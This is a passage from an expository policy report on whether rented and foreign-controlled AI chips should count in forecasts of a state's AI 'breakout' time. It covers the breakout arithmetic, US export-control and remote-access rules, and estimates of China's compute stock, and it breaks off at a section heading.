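# Counting rented and foreign-controlled computing power in estimates of national AI breakout

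## What a national AI breakout estimate counts

An AI breakout is a state's rapid attempt, open or secret, to train a powerful AI system that an agreement forbids or that would give the state a decisive lead over its rivals. A national AI breakout estimate is a forecast of the state's breakout time, which would run from the start of the attempt to the finished system.

The main input to such a forecast is compute, which the Center for a New American Security (2025) describes as specialized chips in very large data centers that supply the computing power to train and run advanced models. Much of the compute that states use belongs to others. Chinese developers rent chips from American cloud companies, and American companies have taken on running data centers in the Gulf. A foreign company, or the government with authority over it, could switch off such chips soon after a breakout began. Including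 or excluding these chips can change an estimate by months, and analysts have no standard practice for deciding whether to count them.

### From uranium to chips

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where analysts of Iran's programme use it to mean producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the time this takes depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the size and purity of its starting uranium stock. The 2015 nuclear deal limited both. Iran had been running more than 10,000 centrifuges of its basic model, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. The deal restricted it to the output of 5,060 for ten years and capped its stock at 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas. American officials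 judged that breakout time had lengthened from two or three months to a year.

Those figures had known weaknesses, which AI estimates share. The milestone was a quantity of material, but a state that reached it still had to design and build an explosive device, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out. Similarly, a state that finishes a training computation still has to test the system and put it to use. The officials also seem to have had Iran's declared plants in mind, although the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* considered a dash at covert sites more likely, since inspectors would almost certainly notice one at the known plants.

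Centrifuges were easier to assign to a country than AI chips are. Iran's centrifuges were in Iran, the Iranian state owned them and Iranian engineers ran them, so nobody had to decide whether location, ownership or operation made them Iran's. With AI chips, the host country, the owner's country and the operator's country are often different.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the term to AI. They define breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain other AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. These activities include making an advanced chip from scratch and building a covert data center. The concept matters to them because deterrence between rivals depends on each side being able to detect and respond to a forbidden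 project before the other can complete it. States could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip plants. Barnett and Scher give no figures for any of this, and they list "compute breakout time" as a topic for research.

An AI system takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for counting the chips. Anyone can copy data, code and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects. Large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, their capacity is easy to measure, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the strategic importance of chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature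 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, member states would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what both are doing.

Sastry and colleagues also list the property of excludability, which means that an owner can keep other people from using a chip. A cloud company can cut a customer off from rented chips by closing an account, whereas keeping Iran from using its own centrifuges took sabotage or bombs. The case for giving rented chips less weight in a breakout estimate starts from this difference.

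### The basic arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data, counting data again each time it is repeated. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, according to the figures that Scher and colleagues use.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of chips with the same peak arithmetic speed as one H100, a data center chip from the American company Nvidia. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of AI progress, uses this unit and notes that it is most directly relevant to training but is also a good proxy for running models. The measure is rough because two stocks of chips with the same total can differ in memory and in the speed of the links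 between chips, and the stock with slower links will train a large model less efficiently.

With a total in H100-equivalents, breakout time for a single training run is a division:

**breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

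If a state's developers have 100,000 H100s, they can complete a training run of 5×10^26 operations, more than a hundred times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, in about 146 days. This assumes the chips average 40% of their peak speed, which for an H100 is 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training.

If 40,000 of the chips belong to a foreign cloud company that refuses from the first day to let the state use them, the other 60,000 need about 244 days to finish the run. Such a prompt refusal is perhaps unlikely, and the company might instead cut the state off on day 30. The whole run needs about 14.6 million chip-days, where a chip-day is the work of one chip in one day. The full 100,000 chips complete 3 million of these in the first 30 days, and the remaining 60,000 chips need another 194 days to do the rest, so the run ends on day 224. Each extra day of access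 to the rented chips brings the end forward by two thirds of a day, because 40,000 is two thirds of 60,000.

The 30 days are the cut-off lag, the time from the start of a breakout until the state can no longer use foreign-controlled compute. The calculation assumes that the developers kept a copy of the half-trained model in the country and lost no time moving the training run.

If utilisation were 50%, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the full 100,000 chips would finish in 117 days instead of 146. That 29-day difference is larger than the 20 days saved by a month of rented access, but much smaller than the roughly 98 days added by leaving out the rented chips altogether. Given this uncertainty about utilisation, an analyst can approximate the cut-off date but needs to decide carefully whether the rented chips count at all.

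The size of the forbidden run matters even more. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, 100,000 H100s would need about seven hours and 60,000 would need less than twelve. A government is unlikely to notice the run, decide what to do and get a cloud company to act in that time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could reach the lower limit of 10^22 in about a week, and 16 chips are easy to rent. When limits are this low, the run ends before the provider cuts off access, so rented compute counts in full for the state that uses it, and how to count it is in dispute only for runs that last for months.

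The formula also assumes that the chips are already installed. A state that has to build a data center first needs longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center allows twelve. If the state in the example lost its 40,000 rented chips on day 30 but had as many in a warehouse, and opened a new data center for them four months later, it would finish around day 194. This would recover 30 of the 78 days that the cut-off added, though a state under export controls may not have spare chips.

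### Who runs the chips, and where

Hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, hold most of the world's AI chips. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that the main American cloud providers hold around 16 million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. Their customers log in over a network and may never learn which building their work runs in.

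Up to four parties can be involved with one chip: the building's landlord, the chip's owner, the customer who uses it, and the operating company. The operator runs the machines and decides who may log in, regardless of who owns the building. In a breakout, the operator has the strongest position in the short run because it can end a customer's access without moving anything.

Foreign-controlled compute can be rented or hosted. Rented compute consists of chips that a foreign company owns or runs and that a state's developers use over a network. Hosted compute consists of chips on a state's territory that a foreign company runs, or that a local company runs under conditions set by a supplier government. A supplier government, usually that of the United States, can order access to end because its law applies to the chips or their operator. The same chips can be both, as when an Emirati developer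 leases time on an American-run campus in Abu Dhabi.

Location and operator divide computing power into four categories. A further question for each category is what a supplier government may demand.

| Where the chips stand | Operator | Example | What a supplier government may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Domestic | Data centers in China that Chinese companies run | Nothing, where the chips are Chinese. For American chips it can refuse sales and servicing, or attach conditions to a licence |
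| At home | Foreign | Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to run | That the operator screen users, refuse some of them, or shut the machines down |
| Abroad | Domestic | Alibaba Cloud's data centers in Malaysia | A licence for American chips, and help from the host country in enforcing it |
| Abroad | Foreign | ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, renting from Oracle in Southeast Asia | That the operator identify the customer, report on it or cut it off |

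The first row shows why location and operator are not enough, since it groups together two stocks of chips over which the American government has different leverage. The Chinese government has been adding to domestic capacity for years, chiefly through its "East Data, West Compute" policy, which Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) dates to 2020. Some of the chips in Chinese data centers were smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. American law forbids those shipments, but once the chips are running, the American government can't order their operators to stop. G42 also buys American chips for itself, under US licences that carry security and reporting conditions. Those chips are also at home under a domestic operator, but Washington can threaten to cut off G42's future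 supplies, spare parts and software.

The reach of American demands depends on rules that have changed several times since the AI diffusion framework of January 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes that framework as an attempt to govern worldwide access to computing power through chips and cloud services.

### Four ways of counting

A count by use includes every chip that the state's developers can log in to, regardless of location or owner. A count by ownership includes only the chips that the state's own firms own or run. A count by territory includes all chips inside the state's borders, even those run by foreign operators, and none outside them. An access-weighted count starts with a broad count and subtracts a share of the foreign-controlled chips, based on how likely the state's developers would be to lose access and how soon.

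The estimate for the state with 100,000 chips depends on how the analyst treats the 40,000 foreign chips, even though the formula and the chips stay the same. Counting by use gives 146 days, and counting by ownership gives 244. Counting by territory gives 146 days if the foreign chips are inside the country and 244 if they are outside it. An analyst who expects a cut-off on day 30 gets 224 days.

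More is known about who owns AI chips than about where they are or who uses them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but the data centers it has identified house only 15% of the total. The post on Chinese cloud rentals can only give a wide range for how much Chinese companies might be renting, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Ownership is therefore the easiest basis for an estimate, though not necessarily the right one.

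Some forecasts count computing power by location in one place and by ownership in another. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* compares regions by the gigawatts of data centers planned in each, but takes China's share of world compute from a database of chip owners. Mixing the two does little harm in a forecast of investment, but in a breakout estimate it could count an American-run campus in Abu Dhabi twice, once for the United Arab Emirates and once for the United States.

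### The missing discount

No published estimate of AI breakout time appears to state a discount for foreign-controlled compute. Few estimates exist, and the two most developed avoid the question in different ways.

One estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers open to the other side's auditors. A state that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This estimate assumes a secret project under close inspection. The project would presumably have no chips that a foreign company could switch off, because those would be among the chips already found. If China instead left the agreement openly, it would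 have all the chips on its soil from the first day, and the estimate would depend on what happened to the chips its companies rent abroad.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a dash by one of two rivals that have agreed to pause. The follower starts six months behind and secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, because both countries keep installing chips and compute doubles every six months. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a measurement of any country. The model represents the follower's research capacity as a single growing quantity, with no term for chips under foreign control.

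Discounting rented or foreign-controlled compute would have less effect in Gan's model than in the simple formula, at least at first. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so if a follower lost 40% of its chips, its own research would slow by a little under a quarter. That research initially supplies only about 19% of the follower's progress, and the rest comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less to copy and the follower depends more on its own chips, so a late cut-off would slow it more than the initial shares suggest. Rented compute also affects how much the window shrinks during the pause. If part of the follower's growth in those years came from foreign cloud companies that stopped serving it once the cheating was discovered, its catch-up time would not fall as far as 5.74 months.

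## How United States rules make foreign access to AI chips conditional

A cloud company earns money by keeping a customer's account open, so in a breakout it would usually close the account only if a government, in most cases the American one, gave it a reason to. American rules on foreign access have changed several times since January 2025 and now affect Chinese and Emirati users quite differently.

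### Why American law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies may need its permission to ship a controlled item out of the United States (an export), to send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or to change who uses it or what it is used for within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). The rules on in-country transfers let BIS regulate a chip even if it is never moved.

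Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A Malaysian company that sells its Nvidia servers to another Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence.

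BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so dividing a legal limit on aggregate TPP by 15,800 converts it into H100-equivalents.

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, with China as the main target. A year later it widened the list of countries and began to require licences based on where a buyer is headquartered. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the headquarters requirement dates from 17 November 2023. It applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American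 arms embargo. That list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, just as its parent in Beijing has.

The subsidiary needed no licence to rent the chips. BIS had issued an opinion in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it took the same view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls applied to the movement of goods and code, and a customer who uses a chip remotely moves neither. BIS could keep chips out of a data center or attach conditions to a licence for them, but where no licence was necessary,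 it had no export-control rule on whom the operator could serve.

### The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to bring nearly all foreign purchases of advanced chips under one system. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to send such chips to any user in any country. Officials would judge each application by the destination, the quantity and the buyer's security measures. They wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries in third countries, but they also thought American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead.

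Exceptions to the licence requirement, and different standards for reviewing applications, produced three tiers of countries. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy chips almost freely for use within the tier. The bottom tier was Group D:5 and Macau, for which BIS would normally refuse licence applications. All other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore and Malaysia, were in the middle tier.

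Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. BIS planned to count shipments against the cap from 1 January 2025. The earlier example, a training run of 5×10^26 operations, would take 292 days on 50,000 H100s. But large quantities of chips could enter a country without counting against its cap.

| Who bought the chips | Limit | Did they count against the host country's cap? |
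|---|---|---|
| A buyer with an ordinary licence | The country's cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | Yes |
| A buyer of small quantities | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (about 1,700 H100s) | No |
| A vetted company from anywhere outside the bottom tier (a national validated end user) | A cap of its own in the host country | No |
| A vetted company from the top tier (a universal validated end user) | At most 25% of its worldwide AI compute outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country | No |

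Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the limit on small orders applied to each recipient, not to the country as a whole. Thirty companies in one country could have imported about 51,000 H100s through small orders in one year, more than the country's three-year cap. An analyst who used the cap as a ceiling on national compute would have missed all of these chips.

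Vetted companies could have added far more computing capacity. A universal validated end user needed only one authorization to build data centers in any country outside the bottom tier, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a US Census Bureau notice to exporters. The company had to own the computing capacity and stay within the geographic limits. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI compute there.

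For an American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents, these limits would have meant at least 1 million in the United States, no more than 500,000 outside the top tier and no more than 140,000 in any one middle-tier country. The 140,000 is nearly three times the country cap, and several companies could have chosen the same country. If the main American cloud providers, with about 16 million H100-equivalents, had all put the full 7% in the Emirates, the total would have come to 1.1 million, enough to finish the example run in about two weeks. BIS left these chips out of the Emirati total, and an analyst who did the same would have estimated a breakout time of ten months.

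BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains which chips counted against a host country's allowance. Chips bought under an ordinary licence counted, but those a company bought after BIS approved it as a validated end user did not.

Chips owned by a local company could also fall outside its country's cap, so the cap was not a count by ownership. An Emirati company could apply to become a national validated end user, receive its own allowance in the Emirates and import chips that did not count against the Emirati cap. The White House put that allowance at about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times what the whole country could import under ordinary licences. A company's nationality decided which status it could apply for, and so how freely it could build, but its chips were left out of the host country's total because it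 had passed American vetting and kept meeting security and reporting requirements.

BIS wanted the owner of the computing equipment to apply, so the company it vetted was not always the operator. An applicant that could not vouch for everything at the site had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask those companies for written assurances. At Stargate UAE, the form of vetting would therefore have depended on who owned the chips, not on who was to run them. Because breakout analysts care first about the operator, the diffusion rule gives them only weak evidence about control.

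### From non-enforcement to repeal

The diffusion rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that vetted companies had until January 2026 to meet the baseline security obligations. On 13 May, two days before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so the caps never stopped a shipment. BIS promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

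The text of the diffusion rule stayed in the federal regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes uncertainty in this period about which parts still applied, since some of them had restated older BIS guidance. BIS settled one such point in its May 2026 guidance, which confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence to buy chips because that requirement was older than the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, on which much of its authority over chips abroad depends.

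Between the announcement and the repeal, BIS also loosened one control on China itself. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have decided case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted such chips outside China.

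Counting computing power by who uses it gives equal weight to an H200 in Shanghai and one that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, but the one in Shanghai is worth more in a breakout because the American government cannot cut off access to it.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS began to regulate some rentals on the day it removed the diffusion rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company from Group D:5 or Macau. BIS again decides where a company is from by where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule also covers access through an intermediary.

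The rule covers data centers "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centers in embargoed countries. BIS was mainly concerned with data centers in third countries. It reviews applications case by case, so a Chinese company can keep renting American chips in Malaysia if BIS approves.

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's faster B200s. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to complete 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty described earlier. They would take about five months to complete a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and more than fifty years to complete one of 5×10^26 operations. The licence requirement covers any rental large enough for a frontier training run, but a state could still use rented chips to break a very strict agreement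 without reaching the threshold.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites on a network that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Unconnected sites would each have their own threshold, but a developer would have trouble training one large model across them. BIS is less clear about whose use it adds together. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If the threshold applies to each customer, one site could serve several Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without needing a licence.

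The licence requirement can begin after the chips are in place. If a Malaysian data center buys 5,000 H100s for a Japanese customer and later leases them to a Chinese one, BIS regards the new use as an in-country transfer. The center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even for a company that had no part in the original purchase. The requirement also covers chips in foreign-made servers, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content. This goes far beyond the opinions of 2009 and 2014, which Wiley says BIS has narrowed but not withdrawn altogether. Under the 2026 rule, BIS still regulates what somebody does with a chip and does not classify logging in to one as an export.

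That distinction causes difficulty with existing services. Many operators had installed their chips and signed their Chinese customers before November 2026, under BIS's own earlier reading of the law. BIS has given them until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

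The threat of losing chip supply deters some operators more than others. A hyperscaler that orders chips every quarter would probably drop a Chinese customer rather than lose its supply. A small company that has filled its only data center and plans no others loses little by keeping such a customer, at least until it needs replacement parts. An analyst who wants to discount Chinese rentals because of this rule therefore needs to know about the operators as well as the number of chips.

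BIS has exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what a user sees. This may be a large exemption for a company like ByteDance. The chips that rank videos for TikTok can often train language models too, so part of the exempt computing power could physically be used for a breakout. Switching it to training would be a new use that needs a licence above the threshold, but the operator would have to notice the switch, and a customer can describe its work inaccurately.

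The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt as long as somebody reports on them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly. If governments tolerate evasion, BIS may respond with import restrictions, a lower status for the country in the export control system, or penalties for particular companies.

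The exemption resembles the favourable treatment that vetted American companies would have had under the diffusion rule, but it doesn't require a company to keep any share of its total compute in the United States or limit the percentage it can put in one country. A hyperscaler could therefore move more than 7% of its chips to Malaysia. If those chips served Chinese customers above the threshold, however, it would need a licence like any other operator.

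Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to several country groups, and the United Arab Emirates belongs to one of them. Microsoft needs no licence to send H100s to its own data center in Malaysia but needs one to send them to the Emirates, so American officials can attach conditions before the chips arrive. The new remote access requirement still leaves an Emirati company free to rent any number of chips abroad, because the Emirates are not under an American arms embargo. Under current rules, the United States controls China's foreign compute mostly according to who the customer is, whereas it controls the Emirates' compute mostly through licences for chips on Emirati soil.

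These rules could change, because BIS is accepting comments on them until 19 January 2027. It issued them as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented. Morrison Foerster encourage companies to comment on the threshold and on the method of adding up linked sites. If the threshold were ten times higher, at 7,600 H100s, a Chinese developer without a licence could rent enough chips to match DeepSeek-R1's training run in about two weeks.

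### Other powers to end access

BIS can also act against a single company. It can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, which stops future shipments but has much less effect on chips that have already arrived. However, if the holder has broken the licence conditions, American rules forbid anyone who knows of the violation to use or service the chips. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it controlled goods. For years this did little to prevent renting, because a listed company could lease time on chips it was not allowed to buy.

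These rules can cover much more activity than they affect in practice. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned in its May 2025 announcement that using certain Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, risked violating American export controls, with penalties of up to imprisonment. The warning might well deter a Gulf cloud company that needs American suppliers, but it gives the American government no way to stop a data center in China that already has the chips.

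Some members of Congress want to give BIS clearer authority over chip rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the 2018 Act. BIS could then require a licence for a Chinese company's connection to a chip in Malaysia without having to find an export or a change of use. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval. BIS issued its November rule under the existing Act, which Johnson says it also cited for skipping the usual notice-and-comment period. The bill would give BIS a firmer basis for telling operators who installed their chips before the rule to stop such rentals.

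Economic sanctions law gives the government its broadest powers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can forbid Americans to do business with a particular company or to supply a particular service to a whole country. The Treasury Department carries out most such orders. In June 2024 it barred Americans from providing certain cloud-based business software to anyone in Russia, effective that September. A similar order about AI computing would bind Amazon or Oracle directly, regardless of who made the chips or when they were installed. Foreign operators are harder to reach, but the Treasury can threaten to sanction them too, and a company that depends on American banks and suppliers would have strong reasons to obey.

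A presidential order issued under the 1977 Act in January 2021 also allows the Commerce Department to restrict foreign customers' accounts with American cloud companies. In January 2024 the department proposed requiring those companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Such checks would make an emergency order more effective, because a state preparing a breakout could open accounts through companies in other countries, and an American operator that did not know whom it was serving would leave those accounts open.

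Emergency sanctions are probably the most relevant of these powers in a breakout. The November rule gives businesses 90 days to adjust to a new requirement, but a president who believed that China had begun a forbidden training run would be unlikely to wait for that period to end. The licence rules may matter more before a breakout, because they affect how many rented chips Chinese companies have when it begins and require operators to find out which of their customers are Chinese.

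### What the tiers can still tell an analyst

People still use the three tiers as a convenient way to group countries. The tiers reflect how American officials distinguished in January 2025 between states they expected to remain reliable, states they wanted to supply under conditions, and states they wanted to keep from getting advanced chips at all. The 7% limit presumably shows how much of an American company's computing power those officials were willing to allow in any one country that was not a close ally.

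The tiers are a poor guide to how many chips countries have now. The cap of 50,000 H100s never bound anyone, so it is not evidence of how many chips a middle-tier country has. Even if fully enforced, it would have left out small orders and the chips of vetted companies, which could have been most of the total in a country with a large American-run campus. Middle-tier countries also now face different rules. The Emirates and Malaysia were both in that tier, but an American cloud company now needs a licence to send chips to the Emirates and only has to report shipments to Malaysia.

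The tiers are also unhelpful in choosing a discount for foreign-controlled chips. BIS designed them to decide which chips a country could receive, whereas a breakout estimate depends on how long the chips keep working after relations break down. A top-tier state could lose American cloud services through emergency sanctions, just as a middle-tier one could. The top-tier state's place on the 2025 list suggests that an American president would be more reluctant to sanction it, but a forbidden training run might overcome that reluctance.

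## Counting all the compute a state's developers can use

A developer needs chips only for the weeks or months of a training run, and the finished model is the same whoever owns them. A count of the compute that developers can use therefore includes rented chips in full. For China, this adds about a million H100-equivalents, which is more than half the total for AI chips inside the country, although there is little evidence for this estimate.

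### Why access may be enough

During training, the developer's software runs on the operator's machines and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The developer can copy the weights to another country, and the copy keeps working after the operator closes the account.

A developer can copy a model's weights home quickly. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes at one byte each, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in under ten minutes. To resume a half-finished run elsewhere, a developer has to save several times as much data, but could still send it home every night. If a supplier government ended access on day 100, the state would lose its future use of the chips and perhaps one day of past work. It would lose none of what it had trained if access ended after the run was over. Iran had no comparable option,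 since uranium from a foreign company's centrifuges would have had to cross a border.

The argument for counting rented compute in full is stronger for training a model than for running it. A state that wants a decisive lead has to run its new model, probably in many copies at once, and that also takes chips. If the rented chips stop working when training ends, the state still has the weights but can use them only as widely as its own chips allow. Counting rented compute in full is therefore better for estimating when a state could finish a forbidden system than for estimating when that system would give it a lead.

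According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. A Singapore-based data center executive quoted by TechSpot called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware and want to comply with American rules. Until November 2026, those rules favoured renting. American licences reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s (Cassia King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), but the same customer could rent any number of Blackwells, Nvidia's faster next generation.

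It is less clear how much of their training these companies do abroad. DeepSeek seems to have trained its best-known models without foreign data centers. It disclosed that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for sale in China.

### How many chips China has

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published two estimates of China's compute. Aqib Zakaria counted chips by where they came from, and Nick Corvino inferred the total from how Chinese companies use them. Zakaria's count has four parts.

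| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The count of legally purchased chips is the most certain part, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. But the total overstates how useful these chips are for training, since nearly half of it comes from about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American rules. An H20 has around 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, which makes it good for serving users. Among Chinese-made chips, Huawei's account for about 700,000 H100-equivalents.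 The number of Huawei chips is fairly well known, but Zakaria doubts that they reach their advertised speed in practice.

Rented chips make up 36% of the total, and probably a larger share of the compute China could use for a frontier training run, since many of them are Blackwells. An analyst who leaves them out because they are foreign removes some of the best training chips from the estimate while keeping the H20s, which are less suited to training.

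#### The smuggled chips

Zakaria took a figure for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security and estimated 2025 himself with a Monte Carlo simulation. This method picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats the process many thousands of times to show how much the totals vary. One news story can change the result a great deal. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors accused executives at the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell Nvidia chips to China.

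Epoch AI reached its higher median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, by averaging two simulations of the same flow. For the export side, it added up nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and officials detect between 10% and 80% of the trade, most likely about a quarter, and arrived at 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000.

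The two smuggling estimates differ more in chip type than in number. Epoch AI's figure is 23% above ChinaTalk's in chips and 47% above it in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Their rough agreement is not strong evidence that either is right, since both build on the Center for a New American Security's work. Using Epoch AI's median in Zakaria's count would raise China's total to about 3.05 million.

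Both figures could be too low. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) conclude in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling. They point out that China records importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers by value than Taiwan records sending there, because China counts servers that arrive through Malaysia and other countries. The trade figures include ordinary servers, but the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia have such a high average price that many must contain AI chips. The figures also run into 2026, whereas Epoch AI stopped at the end of 2025.

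#### Why the second count is weak confirmation

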